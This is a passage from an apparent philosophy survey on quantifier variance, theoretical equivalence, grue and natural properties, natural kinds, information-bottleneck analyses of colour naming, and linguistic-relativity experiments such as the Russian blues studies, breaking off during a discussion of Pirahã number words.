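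*The new collapse argument against quantifier variance* (Sider 2023) discusses a version of the collapse argument by Cian Dorr that doesn't require combining the languages. Dorr talks about the meanings of quantifiers instead of using them. Organicese is a language whose speakers recognise only simples and living things, and Universalese is the universalists' language. Let O(chair) be the proposition that "Something is a chair" expresses in Organicese, and U(chair) the one it expresses in Universalese.

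1. If the Organicese quantifier obeys the introduction rule, being a chair entails being such that O(chair) is true.
2. If the Universalese quantifier obeys the elimination rule, any proposition whose truth follows in this way from something's being a chair also follows from U(chair).
3. So U(chair) entails O(chair). But U(chair) is true and O(chair) is false.

Sider, though not a follower of Hirsch, replies on his behalf. If speakers of each language define "entails" using their own word for "everything", they mean different things by it, so the first two steps can't be combined. If they all share one notion of entailment, Hirsch can deny the first step. There are simples arranged chairwise even though O(chair) is false, so being a chair doesn't entail being such that O(chair) is true. The Organicese quantifier obeys only a weaker introduction rule, which covers the things that Organicese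 speakers recognise. This rule is enough for their everyday reasoning, since they never call anything a chair.

On this reply, only the largest possible language, which treats every portion of the world as a thing, has a quantifier that obeys the introduction rule in full. That language therefore seems special, although Hirsch wanted all the languages to be equal. Sider answers that a quantifier can be the most sensitive to differences in the world without being the right one for asking what really exists. He needs this distinction as much as Hirsch does, because he thinks the right quantifier is one on which very little exists. The distinction is reasonable, but it means the languages are equal in fewer respects than Hirsch's followers might have hoped.

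### Can nihilists explain how universalists talk?

The Tarskian argument, due to John Hawthorne and Matti Eklund, concerns semantic theories of the kind Tarski pioneered. On such a theory, "Bugs is a bunny" is true in the universalists' language because "Bugs" refers to something and "is a bunny" applies to it. Nihilists can't accept this explanation, because they think there is nothing for "Bugs" to refer to. So it seems they can't admit that the universalists' language is possible, which would make modest variance false.

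One response is that nihilists don't need a theory of this kind. Sud and Manley distinguish a theory that pairs whole sentences with translations from one that derives each sentence's truth conditions from the meanings of its words. Nihilists already translate whole sentences when they replace "There is a table" with "There are simples arranged tablewise". They can do this even if they can't state the rule they are following, just as most people speak grammatically even though they can't state the rules of grammar.

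Hirsch and Warren have a bolder response, which is that nihilists can give an ordinary word-by-word theory if they use sets. In the three-object world, a simple version would go like this:

- The name "a+b" stands for the set {a, b}, and the logician's other names work in the same way.
- "Is partly red" applies to a set if at least one of its members is red, and "is partly black" applies if at least one is black.
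- "There is" ranges over all sets of individuals except the empty one, and there are seven of these.

A speaker of Carnap's language can now explain why the logician says that something is partly red and partly black, since {a, b} meets both conditions. But she has to believe in sets and leave them out when she says that there are three objects. A critic could also object that the logician was talking about something he could paint, and nobody can paint a set. Quine would not have been persuaded, because replacing each sum with the set of its individuals is a proxy function, so we can't tell from the truth values of the logician's sentences whether he means sums or sets.

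### When two theories are equivalent

Logicians have more exact tests of whether two theories are equivalent. In *Morita Equivalence*, Barrett and Halvorson (2015) start with definitional equivalence. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if we can add to each one explicit definitions of the other's vocabulary and end up with the same theory. An explicit definition of a new predicate p has the form ∀x(p(x) ↔ φ(x)), where φ uses only vocabulary that the theory already has.

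For example, one theory of ordering might use only "<" and another only "≤". In the first we can define x ≤ y as "x < y or x = y", and in the second we can define x < y as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y". Adding such definitions gives a theory no new content. Once we know how the original words apply, the definitions settle how the new ones do, and we can translate any sentence that contains a new word back into the original vocabulary. Old and New can be translated into each other in the same way.

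The two descriptions of the three-object world are not definitionally equivalent. An explicit definition adds a new word for describing things already in the theory's domain, but it doesn't add things to the domain, so it can't turn three objects into seven. Barrett and Halvorson's best-known example is Euclidean geometry. Tarski formulated it with points alone, other mathematicians have formulated it with lines alone, and David Hilbert used both. Mathematicians have good reason to treat these formulations as one theory, but the formulations can't be definitionally equivalent because they have different kinds of object.

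Barrett and Halvorson therefore defend a looser test, Morita equivalence, which also lets us define new kinds of object. We can do this in four ways:

- Product: form ordered pairs from objects we already have.
- Coproduct: put two kinds together as one kind, without merging any of their members.
- Subsort: keep only the objects that meet some condition.
- Quotient: treat objects as one whenever they stand in a suitable relation, such as having the same shape.

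We can construct lines from points by taking all ordered pairs of different points and treating two pairs as the same whenever all four points lie in a straight line. Each resulting object is a line. We can construct points from lines in a plane by taking pairs of lines that cross and treating two pairs as the same whenever all four lines pass through the same place.

The same method turns Carnap's three objects into the logician's seven. There are 27 ordered triples of a, b and c, if we allow repetitions such as (a, a, b). If we treat triples with the same members as one object, seven objects remain. We can recover Carnap's three by keeping only the objects that have no smaller parts.

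This works because the number of individuals is fixed at three. A general theory of sums would have to cover worlds with any number of individuals. If every combination of n individuals counts as an object, there are 2ⁿ − 1 objects, but we can form only nᵏ lists of length k from those individuals. For any fixed k, 2ⁿ − 1 exceeds nᵏ once n is large enough, so a theory that counts every combination as an object is not Morita equivalent to one that leaves the combinations out. To match it, Carnap's side would need something stronger, such as sets or plural expressions like "some individuals".

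Morita equivalence has independent support as a standard. *A Syntactic Characterization of Morita Equivalence* (2015) proves that, for a large class of theories, it coincides with a notion that mathematicians had defined for different reasons. Barrett and Halvorson also consider a still looser test, categorical equivalence, which compares theories by the overall pattern of mappings among their models. They think it is too loose, because it counts some theories as equivalent that we have good reason to consider different. All of these tests are hard to apply to theories that nobody has written in a formal logical language, and *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) treats that difficulty as unsolved.

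Formal equivalence also isn't enough to show that two theories describe the same facts. Putnam noted that a theory of genetics and a theory of numbers could be intertranslatable in a purely formal sense. His own example needs more than a translation, because Carnap and the logician must be describing the same world. Marvan asks how we know that they are, when any neutral description of that world would bring back the single inventory that Putnam rejected. He answers that we simply grasp that they are, which is plausible for three coloured individuals but less helpful for things nobody can observe.

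In his last years Putnam preferred an example from physics. Fermions, such as quarks, can't share a quantum state, but bosons, such as photons, can. In certain models, physicists can convert a description in terms of fermions into one in terms of bosons that yields the same predictions. This example is better than sums in one respect, because both kinds of particle figure in scientific laws, whereas the sum of someone's nose and the Eiffel Tower does not. But it doesn't follow that the two descriptions agree about what exists. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) warns that theories related in this way can disagree once we interpret them, even if they pass a formal test.

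Barrett and Halvorson (2016), in *From Geometry to Conceptual Relativity*, show that there is a precise sense in which the geometries of points and of lines are equally correct, as Putnam and Goodman had claimed. They argue that this doesn't undermine metaphysical realism. A realist could, for instance, say that points and lines both exist and that each theory explicitly mentions only one of them. Koslicki's realists also ask whether points or lines are fundamental. A translation that preserves every theorem of geometry can't settle this, because neither theory contains the word "fundamental".

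## Whether some concepts match the structure of the world

Anyone who asks whether points or lines are fundamental assumes that the world has a structure of its own, and that an entirely true description can still fit it badly. Much of the debate about this assumption goes back to "grue", a colour word that Nelson Goodman invented in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

### Grue and bleen

A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date T, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before T. A thing is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before T, or if it is green and nobody examines it before T. A thing does not have to change colour to be grue.

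Every emerald anyone has examined so far was green. Since T hasn't arrived, each of them was also grue. Our observations therefore fit both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue". But a new emerald dug up after T will be green if the first claim is true and blue if the second is true. We could define similar words with red or yellow in place of blue, so the emeralds we have seen fit any prediction about the colour of the ones we haven't.

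It is tempting to say that "grue" is defective because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define our words:

| Word | If someone examines the thing before T | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | it is green | it is blue |
| Bleen | it is blue | it is green |
| Green | it is grue | it is bleen |
| Blue | it is bleen | it is grue |

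Warren's *Gruesome Counterfactuals* discusses one of the most popular ways to break this tie. A green emerald that a jeweller has examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue. That seems right, but someone who thinks in terms of grue and bleen could insist that the emerald would still have been grue, and so would have been blue. We reject that because we assume that whether an emerald is green doesn't depend on whether anyone examines it, while a grue speaker assumes the same about whether it is grue.

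Goodman himself argued that we should rely on "green" because people have often used it in successful predictions. This ranks "green" above "grue" only because of our history, so a community that had always used "grue" could defend it in the same way.

Speakers of the grue language can state every truth that we can, and they don't have to make bad predictions. They could predict that emeralds found after T will be bleen, which is our own prediction in other words. In *Ontological Realism*, Sider (2009) argues that people who choose the wrong groupings still fail to understand the world. He imagines a world filled with matter that is red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. People could divide it along a different plane and say true things about each side, but they would miss something about how the world is divided.

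The example is persuasive, but it is hard to say what the people in it would miss. If their language can translate ours, they can say where the red stops. They can even translate "Being green is a more natural grouping than being grue". So they need not be ignorant of any fact, and Sider has to say that thinking in the wrong terms is a failure in itself.

### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, uses the word "property" for any class of things, actual or merely possible. Ten things, for example, form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes, and any two of the things are both members of 2⁸ = 256 of those classes, whether they are perfect duplicates or have nothing obvious in common. We therefore can't tell which things resemble each other by counting the properties they share.

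Lewis concluded that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share these properties really resemble each other, and the properties help determine what things can cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* notes that most later writers follow Lewis in holding that naturalness comes in degrees, with a maximum. Having a certain electric charge may be perfectly natural, while being metallic is natural only to some degree. Lewis left open what makes a property natural. Things that have it may literally share a component, as the philosopher David Armstrong thought, or naturalness may have no further explanation.

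Lewis's main argument for natural properties was that philosophers need them for so many purposes. One is to explain what a law of nature is. Lewis thought that the laws are the regularities in the best system of truths, which is the system that best combines simplicity with information. But how simple a system is depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Suppose someone invents a predicate F that applies to everything in the possible worlds where a given system is true, and to nothing in any other world. "Everything is F" then gives as much information as the whole system. If such an axiom counted as simple, the best system could include every truth and still be simple, and every accidental regularity would be a law. To prevent this, Lewis required the axioms to mention only perfectly natural properties.

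He also thought that natural properties explain what physicists discover. When physicists found that neutrinos aren't all alike, they discovered that some natural property distinguishes them. The discovery wasn't that different neutrinos belong to different classes, since anyone could have known that in advance.

Bhogal's *The Package Deal Account of Naturalness* lists induction among the notions that Lewis thought required natural properties. If being green is more natural than being grue, then green things resemble each other in a way that grue things don't. That would explain why we are right to expect the next emerald to be green.

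The usefulness of perfectly natural properties gives philosophers less reason to believe in them if other accounts work as well without them. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) compares several versions of Lewis's account of laws that don't use these properties, and tries to extend the same approach to his accounts of resemblance, causation and reference.

### Why "cat" refers to cats

Lewis also used natural properties to answer Putnam's permutation argument, which reassigns the reference of every word without changing the truth value of any sentence. He thought Putnam wrongly assumed that only what we say and think can settle what our words refer to. In his view, reference also depends on how natural the candidates are. Being a cat is a much more natural property than being a cat in some possible worlds and a cherry in others, so "cat" refers to cats.

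Putnam could reinterpret the word "natural", just as he reinterpreted "causes". But as Sider (2022) points out in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, Lewis was proposing that naturalness itself helps to fix reference, whether or not we add a sentence about it to our theory.

Lewis extended the idea from properties to objects. He compared a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Density and chemical composition change abruptly where Bruce ends, but not where the chunk ends, so Bruce is much easier to refer to. The same contrast gives a reason to translate Quine's "gavagai" as "rabbit", because an attached ear has no sharp boundary where it joins the head, and a rabbit stage has none where it joins the next stage.

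Kripke's example of "quaddition" raises the same problem about thought. Quadding two numbers gives their sum unless either is above a certain limit, in which case it gives 5. If a woman has never worked with numbers above the limit, everything she has done fits both adding and quadding. Lewis held that she means addition by default because it is more natural than quaddition. She could mean quaddition, but only if she did something to show it, such as deciding to quadd from now on.

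Naturalness can't rule out every permutation. If a world had two halves that were exact copies of each other, we could swap each thing with its twin, and every predicate for a natural property would still apply to the same things. Names would refer to different things, but not to less natural ones. This gap is minor, since our world is presumably not like that. A more serious difficulty is that Lewis took it as obvious that our words have fairly determinate reference, and Quine denied that they do. Lewis's account shows how reference could be determinate, but it gives Quine little reason to believe that it is.

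### Sider on "there is"

Lewis ranked the meanings of predicates, and Sider extends the idea to logical words. He thinks one meaning of "there is" fits the world's structure best, so he rejects quantifier variance, the view that the phrase has many possible meanings and none is privileged. One objection is that existing doesn't make things similar. Sider replies that the similarity is between facts. The fact that something is human is like the fact that something is in North America, because in each case something is a certain way.

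His argument that ontological disputes are substantive goes roughly like this:

1. We have reason to believe in the structure that our best theories need, just as Quine thought we should believe in the objects they need.
2. Every serious theory, from physics to common sense, uses "there is" or something equivalent.
3. So "there is" probably matches part of the world's structure.
4. Questions that we ask in words that match the world's structure are substantive.
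5. So questions about what there is are substantive.

Sider offers geometry as a precedent. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out that we can describe space and time as curved, or as flat but containing forces that distort every object. Reichenbach thought that the choice was a convention. Sider thinks that most of us disagree, and that we can disagree only if some geometrical relations match the structure of space and time better than others. Everyone accepts, though, that the choice between metres and feet is a convention. We all have to distinguish real structure from conventions of description, and Sider thinks that "there is" matches real structure.

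A critic might answer that ordinary English speakers don't use "there is" in the sense that interests Sider. Sud and Manley suggest that a community could keep a less natural meaning for the phrase if its members treated "There are no tables" as almost true by definition. Sider proposes that philosophers speak a new language, Ontologese. They stipulate that "there is" has whatever highly natural meaning fits its logical role, and that everyday remarks about tables don't affect what it means. If there is such a meaning, people who argue about tables in Ontologese aren't talking past each other.

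The weak step is from 2 to 3. Physicists who recognise only particles and physicists who also recognise every combination of particles both need "there is", but they can make the same predictions, so their success doesn't show that one meaning of "there is" is better than the other. Sider compares "there is" with "electron", which the success of particle physics suggests has a single natural meaning. But if physicists started applying "electron" to protons and changed nothing else, their predictions would fail. So his argument gives some reason to think that the world contains objects of some kind, but much less reason to think it favours one way of counting them.

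### How could anyone know which properties are natural?

Lewis thought that physicists discover natural properties together with the laws that involve them. But suppose a rival group of physicists redefines every term in the way Goodman defined "grue", using some future date T, and adopts laws that look simple in those terms. Both their theory and ours fit everything observed before T, so each group can claim that its success shows its terms are natural. Waiting until T would settle this dispute, but we can construct another rival theory for every later date.

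Simplicity doesn't settle whether some concepts match the structure of the world either. "Everything is F" looks simpler than any real theory, so we would have to know which properties are natural before we could use simplicity to find the laws. Bas van Fraassen raised a similar objection in 1989. Titelbaum argues in *Not Enough There There* that our evidence never contains enough information to favour one conclusion over another, and that distinguishing natural from unnatural properties doesn't help.

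Realists can fairly reply that nobody, including their critics, can learn from experience without treating some groupings as more promising than others. But then natural properties don't solve Goodman's problem about evidence. If they exist, green emeralds really are alike, but we still have to trust our own groupings to find that out.

### What is wrong with a strange language?

Eli Hirsch's *Dividing Reality* (1993) discusses languages that are strange without mentioning dates. One has these words:

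- "gricular", for things that are green or circular
- "grincular", for things that are green or not circular
- "ngricular", for things that are not green or are circular

A thing is green if and only if it is both gricular and grincular, and circular if and only if it is both gricular and ngricular. Speakers of this language can therefore say everything about green and circular things that we can, and they need not expect anything different.

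Hirsch found it surprisingly hard to say what would be wrong with such a language. We would find it slow and difficult to learn, but that may only be because of how human brains work, and other creatures might find it easy. A realist can add that being green is more natural than being gricular. But the speakers can already refer to green things with two words, so the realist needs a further principle that natural properties should have their own simple words. It isn't clear what would justify this principle, apart from convenience.

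### Why match the structure?

Dasgupta, in *Realism and the Absence of Value*, turns this difficulty into a general objection, which he calls the problem of missing value. Realists think that we ought to theorise in terms of natural properties. Suppose someone calls a property "shmatural" if it stands to a natural property as grue stands to green, and says that we ought to theorise in terms of shmatural properties instead. Realists then have to explain why naturalness is more worth caring about. Dasgupta thinks that calling a property "natural" doesn't make it valuable, just as, in Lewis's example, being named Armstrong doesn't give a person mighty biceps. He considers several possible explanations of its value, finds none of them adequate, and suggests returning to a view like Goodman's, on which the world is a "structureless mess" and we supply the categories.

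In his 2022 paper, Sider sketches an answer. Perhaps scientists should look for simple generalisations about natural properties because many such generalisations are true in our world, so people who look for them tend to succeed. Dasgupta can respond that many simple generalisations about shmatural properties are also true in our world, and that we could have used "should" in a way that favoured looking for those.

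Sider grants this but denies that it makes the value of naturalness arbitrary. On his account, a claim isn't objective if it would have been false on another meaning of its words that serves the same purpose and is just as natural. Whether a drink made with apple liqueur is a martini isn't objective, because we could just as well have used "martini" more strictly. But suppose there is exactly one lithium atom on Mars, and someone defines "lithium" to exclude it. "There is lithium on Mars" is false on that definition, but the claim is still objective because the definition is so unnatural. Sider thinks a meaning of "should" based on shmatural properties is also too unnatural to threaten objectivity.

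He has shown that realists can hold a consistent position. But his defence uses naturalness to explain why naturalness matters, and he admits that it may not persuade anyone who doubts this. Andrews tries to answer Dasgupta without realist assumptions, by arguing that anti-realists face a similar challenge. For example, if Goodman thinks we should prefer words with a successful history, we can ask why anyone should care about that. This seems to me a better reply, though at most it shows that neither side has an advantage.

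Dasgupta's objection doesn't make the choice between predictions arbitrary. People who expect emeralds to be grue will be wrong if the emeralds dug up after T are green, and they can regret that without caring about naturalness. The objection is much stronger against ranking languages that lead to the same predictions, such as Hirsch's and ours.

### Alien languages

Lewis and Sider compare possible meanings for the sorts of words we already have. In *Alien Structure* (2024), Matti Eklund considers languages that, unlike ours, aren't organised around names, predicates and quantifiers. "It is raining" gives a faint idea of how such a language might work, since "it" doesn't name a thing that rains. Eklund asks whether such a language could be better suited to describing reality than any language like ours. If so, the meanings that Lewis and Sider rank highest would be the best only among those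 available in languages like ours.

The possibility that an alien language might describe the world better is compatible with the idea of structure, since anyone who raises it already accepts that descriptions can match the world more or less well. But it weakens Sider's argument from the success of "there is", because every theory people have tried was made by humans, who may all think in terms of objects. Sider considers a language that mentions stuff instead of things, but notes that making one rich enough would be a challenge.

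### Kinds without a single best list

Some philosophers believe in real kinds but don't believe that physics, or any other science, provides the one best list of them. In *Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty (2022) defines realism about kinds as the view that kinds exist independently of anyone's thinking that they exist. He adds that this definition allows for kinds that involve minds. Beliefs, for example, might be a real kind even though they wouldn't exist without minds.

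Richard Boyd held that many kinds are clusters of properties that one or more mechanisms keep together. Brown bears tend to share a diet, a size and a habit of sleeping through the winter because they interbreed, develop in similar ways and face similar conditions. No single property is essential, so a bear that stays awake all winter is still a brown bear. Kinds are useful for prediction because, if an animal has some of the properties, the mechanisms make it likely to have the others. No mechanism ties being born on a Tuesday to anything else about an animal, so Calendar's categories aren't kinds.

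Boyd's account also explains our preference for "green" over "grue". Traces of metals such as chromium make emeralds green, and the crystal doesn't grow differently if nobody will examine it before T. But a speaker of the grue language could redescribe chromium in the same way, so Boyd has to assume that some descriptions of mechanisms are better than others. Carl Craver argued in 2009 that scientists' interests partly determine where one mechanism ends and another begins. Boyd can accept much of this, since he thought that a kind is natural relative to a field of research.

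In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré defends what he calls promiscuous realism, the view that there are many real ways of classifying the same things, which cut across one another, and that none is privileged. For example, timber merchants sell wood from several kinds of tree as cedar because it is fragrant and resists rot, while botanists put those trees in different families. The similarities in the wood are as real as the trees' ancestry, although only people who work with wood have much reason to group the trees by them.

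Promiscuous realism may admit too many kinds. Tuesday animals also have something real in common, and an astrologer might take an interest in it. Dupré can exclude them by requiring, as Taylor does, that a classification actually serve its purpose. But then the ranking of classifications depends mostly on purposes, and calling the kinds real adds only that the similarities existed before anyone used them.

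These accounts give different verdicts on the cases discussed so far:

| | Green or grue | Mammals or Tuesday animals | Bears by interbreeding or by niche | Three objects or seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Green | Mammals | Whichever grouping is more natural | No verdict from natural properties alone |
| Sider | Green | Mammals | Whichever grouping is more natural | Whichever count uses the best meaning of "there is" |
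| Boyd | Green | Mammals | Possibly both, in different fields | No verdict |
| Dupré | Green, for prediction | Mammals, for nearly every purpose | Both, for different purposes | No verdict |

Lewis's account is hard to apply to the bears. He later suggested that a property is more natural the more simply we can define it from the perfectly natural ones, but nobody can define a species of bear in terms of charge and mass, let alone compare the lengths of two such definitions. Boyd's account is easier to use, because biologists can find out whether bears interbreed and whether a shared environment keeps their habits alike. With it we can rank many of the classifications that scientists argue about, but we have to give up the idea that they all belong in a single ranking.

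## Scoring categories by what they are used for

A ranking that holds for only one purpose can still be exact. Suppose there are four equally common shades of grey, numbered 1 to 4 from light to dark. A speaker sees one and describes it to a listener using one of only two available words. The listener guesses the number, and we score the words by the average squared difference between the guess and the true number.

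If one word covers shades 1 and 2 and the other covers 3 and 4, the listener's best guesses are 1.5 and 3.5. He is always off by 0.5, so the average squared error is 0.25. If one word covers 1 and 3 and the other covers 2 and 4, his best guesses are 2 and 3, and he is always off by 1, so the average squared error is 1. In both cases, the word he hears carries one bit of information, the amount in a choice between two equally likely options.

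But suppose the listener only needs to know whether the number is odd or even, perhaps because a shop keeps its odd-numbered paints upstairs. The order then reverses:

| Grouping | Average squared error in guessing the shade | Chance of getting odd or even right | Chance of telling an end shade from a middle one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
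| 1–4 and 2–3 | 1.25 | 50% | 100% |

The shopkeeper and her customers can choose what they want to know. Once they have chosen, there is a fact about which grouping serves them best, and they can be wrong about it.

We could try to rank the groupings without mentioning a purpose. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) proposes scoring a way of dividing experience by its redundancy, which is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the parts separately rather than together. For a long random run of the four shades, the three groupings seem to tie. A complete record takes two bits per shade. Each grouping also takes two, one for the word and one for which of its two shades appeared, so none adds redundancy. The measure might do better on a richer record, in which some features tend to occur together. But it depends on the lengths of the shortest possible descriptions,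 which no program can calculate in general.

### Complexity against accuracy

Vocabularies also differ in how many bits they need on average. If one word covers shade 1 and another covers 2, 3 and 4, the average squared error is 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 from an even split. But this vocabulary needs only 0.81 bits, because the speaker uses the same word three-quarters of the time. Having four words removes the error but takes two bits, while a single word takes no bits and has an error of 1.25. To choose between these vocabularies, we have to decide how much extra error we would accept to save a bit.

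In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek published a way to measure both sides of this trade-off in bits, called the information bottleneck. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, applied it to colour words. Their speaker has a meaning M in mind, which is a spread of probabilities over colours, since nobody perceives colours with perfect precision. She chooses a word W. The listener knows how speakers use each word, and works out how likely each colour U is. The best vocabulary is the one that minimises

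F = I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

I(M;W) is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits a word carries about the speaker's meaning. I(W;U) is its accuracy, the number of bits a word carries about the colour. β, which is at least 1, sets how much accuracy matters compared with complexity. When β is 1, the best vocabulary has a single word for everything, and when β is very large, it has a separate word for every colour.

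In the four-shade example, suppose that a speaker who sees shade 2 thinks it equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. If she sees shade 1, she gives shade 1 a probability of two-thirds and shade 2 one-third, and the darker shades mirror this. Both of the first two groupings still have a complexity of one bit. But the words that group 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 give the listener 0.54 bits about the shade, while those that group 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 give him only 0.08. If the speaker saw every shade perfectly, each grouping would give him exactly one bit. So in this example, grouping neighbouring shades scores higher on the bottleneck measure only because people confuse them.

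### Colour words around the world

The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages in nonindustrialised societies name 330 colour chips. It had about 24 participants per language, according to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*. Zaslavsky and colleagues used this data along with data from English. They treated each language as a single average speaker and placed the chips in a standard model of human vision, in which the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. They used the naming data to estimate how often people need to mention each colour, so they tested their model on languages they had left out of that estimate.

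For each language, they found the best-fitting value of β and measured how far the language fell short of the best possible score. The average shortfall was 0.18 bits. The best-fitting values of β averaged 1.03, so accuracy has only slightly more weight than simplicity in these languages.

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether almost any sensible vocabulary would score well. They shifted each language's categories around the colour wheel to make 39 variants, with boundaries in the same arrangement but at different hues. The real language scored better than all its variants in 93 per cent of cases, and better than most of them in the rest. People could learn a shifted vocabulary and state truths in it, but its boundaries would suit human eyes less well, so they would have a worse scheme, as the speakers of Calendar do.

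The test doesn't rank real languages against each other. Agarabi and Dyimini each have six main colour categories, but Dyimini speakers agree more about which colours are blue, so the model gives Dyimini a higher complexity. Neither language is better until we say how much accuracy matters. Efficient vocabularies can therefore be on a par with each other, even though many other vocabularies are worse than all of them.

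As β increases, the best vocabulary splits its categories one by one. The order roughly matches the one Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969, in which languages first distinguish dark from light, then add red, then green and yellow, then blue. The model's main failure is that it predicts yellow should appear first, but the simplest vocabularies in the survey have no dominant category for it.

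Researchers later studied how languages become efficient. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, simulated speakers who learn colour words from an earlier generation and then use them to communicate. Learning and communication together produced efficient vocabularies resembling human ones more clearly than either did alone. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, found a similar trade-off in neural networks that played a colour-discrimination game, but only when the networks used separate symbols rather than continuous signals. They concluded that the trade-off doesn't depend on anything special about human biology.

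Researchers also dispute what people need colour words for. In 2017 Edward Gibson and colleagues argued that languages distinguish warm colours more precisely because the objects people talk about tend to have warm colours. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) replies that colour perception alone could explain this pattern, but also finds signs that need has an influence.

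Treating a language as one average speaker hides a lot of variation. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that among the Hadza of Tanzania, the average person named only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and each tile received about eight different names. Real listeners aren't ideal either. In *The color communication game* (Brown and Lindsey 2023), 70 pairs of English speakers and 63 pairs of Somali speakers played a game in which one person named a colour and the other tried to pick it out. An average speaker matched with an ideal listener could easily score higher than two actual people do.

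More importantly for ranking, the score assumes that colour words are meant to let a listener work out the colour. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* looks for the colour categories that best help someone identify the kind of object in a photograph, such as an apple or a banana. A vocabulary that is nearly the best for one task may not be for the other. The survey's results also depend on human vision, so they are no reason to think that bees, which can see ultraviolet light, should divide colours as we do.

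### Whorf and the Russian blues

People who grow up with a vocabulary may come to think in its terms. The linguist Whorf, who said Hopi metaphysics couldn't be calibrated with that of English, wrote in 1940 that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages". He worked as a fire-prevention inspector and described people who were careful around full petrol drums but smoked near "empty" ones, which contained explosive vapour.

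Closer study contradicted Whorf's best-known claim, that Hopi has no words or constructions that refer directly to time. In 1983 the linguist Ekkehart Malotki published more than 600 pages on how Hopi speakers talk about time. Whorf's method was also circular, because he took differences between languages as his evidence that their speakers think differently. To test whether speakers of different languages think differently, we need a measure of thought other than what people say.

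Memory for colours is one such measure. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* discusses experiments in which people briefly see a colour and then pick it out from a pair. English speakers do better if the two colours fall on opposite sides of the boundary between green and blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better across the boundaries of their own colour words. But the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people may remember the word as well as the colour, which wouldn't show that they see or think about colours differently.

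*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment that avoids this objection. Russian has no single ordinary word for blue, so speakers must choose between "goluboy" (light blue) and "siniy" (dark blue). Participants saw three blue squares and had to say which of the bottom two matched the top one as quickly as possible. The squares stayed in view, so nobody had to remember them. In some blocks participants also silently rehearsed an eight-digit number, which made it harder to use words, and in others they memorized a pattern of black squares.

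After exclusions, there were 21 speakers of each language. Their average times in milliseconds for the more similar colours were:

| Second task | Russian speakers, different words | Russian speakers, same word | English speakers, across light and dark blue | English speakers, within light or dark blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Remember a pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
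| Rehearse digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

Russian speakers were about an eighth of a second faster if the two colours had different Russian names. Rehearsing digits removed this advantage, but remembering a pattern didn't. Winawer and colleagues concluded that people use words while making the comparison, and that the language hasn't permanently changed Russian speakers' eyesight. Without a second task, however, the Russian speakers were less accurate when the names differed (87 per cent against 93), although further analyses suggested they weren't just trading accuracy for speed.

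In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) repeated the basic task with 40 trials for each pair of colours instead of the original four. They tested 17 Russian speakers and 18 controls, mostly native English speakers, in Aberdeen, and 20 Russian speakers in Moscow. None of the three groups was reliably faster when the colours fell on opposite sides of the boundary. Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the original effect came from brightness. Dark blues are harder to tell apart, and the slower Russian group may have had particular trouble with them, which would raise the average time for colours with the same name.

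This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The same colours appeared in every block of the original experiment, so brightness alone doesn't obviously explain why the digits removed the effect and the pattern didn't. Martinovic and colleagues didn't repeat those conditions. They also couldn't display all the original blues, and the Russian speakers in Aberdeen had all learned a second language early. They found that these speakers had a sharper boundary between the two blues than the controls had between light and dark blue. But in Moscow, the boundary between the two blues shifted when participants saw more light or more dark examples, while the boundary between light blue and green did not.

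Recordings of brain activity had seemed to be stronger evidence. A well-known study of Greek speakers, whose language also has two basic words for blue, found an early brain response suggesting that the two blues differed more for them than two greens did. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, used the same method with Russian speakers. The results were about three times more probable if blue and green produced equal responses than if they didn't, and further experiments indicated that the early response depends on contrast, not colour words. Language might still affect later stages, such as attention. When targets appear in a rapid sequence and people miss many of them, Greek and Russian speakers notice contrasts between light and dark blue more often than similar contrasts between greens, but German speakers don't.

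Even if the original result is correct, it is not evidence of deep untranslatability. The English speakers in Winawer's experiment placed the boundary between light and dark blue almost exactly where the Russian speakers placed theirs. A translator can write "light blue" for "goluboy", and "goluboy or siniy" for "blue". The disagreement is over whether having separate words helps people tell the shades apart a fraction of a second faster.

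### Number without number words

The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, are a harder case. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon reported that their language has words for roughly one, roughly two and many. He set out rows of up to ten objects and asked a few adults to lay out the same number of batteries. They did well with two or three objects, but with more, their answers were approximate, with a spread of about 15 per cent of the correct number. Gordon concluded that people without number words can't represent larger numbers exactly.

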